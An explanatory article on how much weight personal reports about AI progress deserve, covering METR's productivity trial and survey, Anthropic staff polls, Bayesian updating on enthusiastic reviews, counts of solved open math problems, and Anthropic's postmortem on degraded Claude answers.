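METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial recorded. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

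Such choices can have a large effect. Say a developer has six tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and four that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 35, a saving of 68%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%. METR says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, so the real distortion is probably smaller than in this example. But it may be greatest for the people who use AI most.

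The tasks that developers did submit also caused measurement problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looked faster than it was. Other developers ran an agent in the background while they did something else, and couldn't easily say how long the task had taken.

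A developer's refusal to work without AI is a kind of personal report, and unlike an enthusiastic post, it means giving up paid work. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the refusals may have been about money. People can also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant, whether or not it makes them faster. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

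### From threefold to twelvefold

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Reports of a large gain in speed and a smaller gain in value can both be right. Someone might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and use AI in the other ten to build data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. That is 120 hours of work done in 40, a threefold gain in speed. But hardly anyone would have spent 90 hours on those dashboards. If they are worth as much as 30 hours of ordinary work, the week is only 1.5 times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

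Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others' claims because their descriptions didn't match what it knew about agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

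METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. The survey also wasn't a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Time records can also give high numbers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates, from the transcripts of seven METR technical staff, that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, because people choose which tasks to give to AI and still have other work to do.

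Anthropic's staff have reported the largest productivity gains. In a small survey about Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold, according to a post reproduced in *Wunan's Shortform*. A later poll about Claude Mythos Preview found a fourfold gain. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae gives twelvefold as the top of the range rather than the average.

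METR discounted these answers because staff put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures are easier to reconcile if staff were thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI. Someone who is 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest finishes everything only 1.8 times as fast. Faster staff may also have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

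Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a useful way to check what such a number means. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be just as happy with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If the figure were twelve times, those employees would finish a 40-hour week in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Probably few of the people who answered the poll had that in mind.

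In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a copy of the post with comments, one reader suggests correcting the fourfold figure by the gap in METR's trial, and arrives at 1.5-fold or less. Applying the gap directly would give about 2.7-fold. Developers in the trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. But there is no good reason to expect different people with much better tools to make the same error.

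Counting output doesn't rely on people's memory, but it doesn't measure how valuable the output is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and this is a big assumption because agents can easily write long code.

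Self-reports can also understate progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was little evidence for it, partly because the sample was small and the framing was poor. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it's hard to say exactly how much.

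### How far one report should move a belief

You can use Bayes' rule to work out what a report is worth. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new model is a large advance, and a friend who tries it is enthusiastic. From past releases, you know this friend is enthusiastic about 80% of large advances, but also 60% of small ones.

Out of 100 such releases, 30 would be large advances, and the friend would praise 24 of them. The other 70 would be small ones, and the friend would praise 42. So 24 of the 66 praised releases, or about 36%, would be large advances, which means the friend's praise raises your estimate by only six percentage points from the original 30%.

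In terms of odds, you start at 30 to 70 and multiply by the likelihood ratio, 80/60. The update depends on this ratio, not on how strongly the friend feels. Had they been disappointed, the ratio would have been 20/40, and your belief would have dropped from 30% to about 18%. When someone is usually pleased, their disappointment is more informative than their pleasure. Romero (2025) similarly remarks in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* that people take an optimist's rare pessimism more seriously.

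Praise can be stronger evidence when it comes from a critic who is hard to please. If a critic is enthusiastic about 40% of large advances and 5% of small ones, one enthusiastic review raises your belief that an advance is large from 30% to 77%. Praise from a reviewer who calls every release a breakthrough shouldn't change your mind at all, because that reviewer would have praised a small advance too.

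Ten enthusiastic friends, each with the original ratio, would raise a probability of 30% to 88%, but only if their reactions were independent. People often see the same launch demonstration and read one another's posts before they form an opinion, and in the extreme case ten reports are worth no more than one. People also tend to post when they have something striking to show. If a million people try a model and one in a thousand gets an astonishing result, there could be a thousand astonishing posts about a model that hardly changed anything for everyone else.

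### One success and a success rate

A single report can be conclusive if others can check its claim without trusting the person who made it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. This shows that a mathematician working with AI can prove a theorem of that difficulty, and nobody needs to trust Alpöge's impressions to accept it.

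But the proof doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, which a person needs to know when choosing which problems to give to a model. It would be just as valid if it were the only success in a thousand attempts on famous problems.

Failures are less conclusive than successes. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at similar tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that rate fails all 20 about one time in 20. A report that a model failed at a task is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task, especially if the person tried only once.

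Calculating a success rate requires a fixed list of problems that includes the unsolved ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from early December, djbinder (2026) used the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often. Of these, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

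Counting solved problems against the list turns a few spectacular stories into a measurement. Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the old record. The rate can't last, since only 68 problems remain on the list. Ranking problems by mentions also reduces the risk of including them because AI happened to solve them. djbinder used a longer list of 300 to check another common impression, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the count doesn't support that impression.

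The count gives a rate per listed problem, not per attempt. A company might have solved its share on the first try with little computing, or used a lot of computing on failures that nobody published. The count also doesn't compare one model generation with the next, which would require giving both the same problems, help and budget.

### When people say a model has got worse

Soon after many releases, some users complain that the model has declined, which can happen even if the model hasn't changed. If a model gets 70% of each user's tasks right, about one new user in six will see it succeed on all of their first five tasks. On average, it will then fail three of their next ten, so it will seem to those users to have got worse. People also tend to give a model harder work once they trust it, which can add to this impression.

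One commenter on Valentine's post made fast progress on a hobby project for a few days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then the model started adding code around a bug instead of fixing it. The commenter suspected that something had changed, but wrote that even the older models were now getting stuck in the same way. The cause may therefore be that the project had grown more complicated, at least as much as any change in the new model.

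Some complaints are right, however. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirmed that three separate faults were responsible. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

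In this case, users' reports revealed a problem that Anthropic's tests had missed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The complaints were confusing, though, because the faults had different symptoms and affected different services. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

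The complaints were still poor evidence about the cause. A complaint can show that something is wrong with a service, but not whether the company changed the model, its settings or the machines it runs on. Many users suspect companies of secretly weakening models to save money, but Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

### What makes a report informative

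A user who had saved 20 prompts in July 2025, along with the answers, could have run them again in late August and compared the results. Reusing the same prompts keeps the difficulty constant, so the user won't mistake the effect of asking harder questions for a decline in the model. Each prompt needs several runs, because the quality of a model's answers can vary by chance. The prompts should also include ones the old model got right, since a set made up only of its failures can show improvement but not decline.

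The comparison is better still if the person doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Willison quotes a 2024 remark by the journalist Benj Edwards, who called side-by-side votes on unnamed models "vibemarking" and considered them a better guide to subjective experience than benchmarks. One person can run a blind comparison by having someone else shuffle the answers. If the new model wins 15 of 20 comparisons, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. A pleasant style can still sway a blind vote, so for code or calculations it's better to check whether the answer works.

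The baseline should include the old model's name and settings, the date of the last serious attempt, and the tools each model had. For claims about productivity, it should also specify whether the gain is in speed or value and whether it covers all of someone's work or only the part they give to AI. METR suggests asking managers as well as workers. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare the gains they forecast with the ones they later report. A stronger test would be to have some of them work without AI for a month.

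Personal reports are more useful as evidence when people count failures as carefully as successes. A report like "It fixed a bug that had beaten me for a week" shows that the model can do something impressive. Someone deciding whether to switch models would learn more from "It fixed 26 of 40 saved bugs, up from 19, and broke working code three times instead of once."
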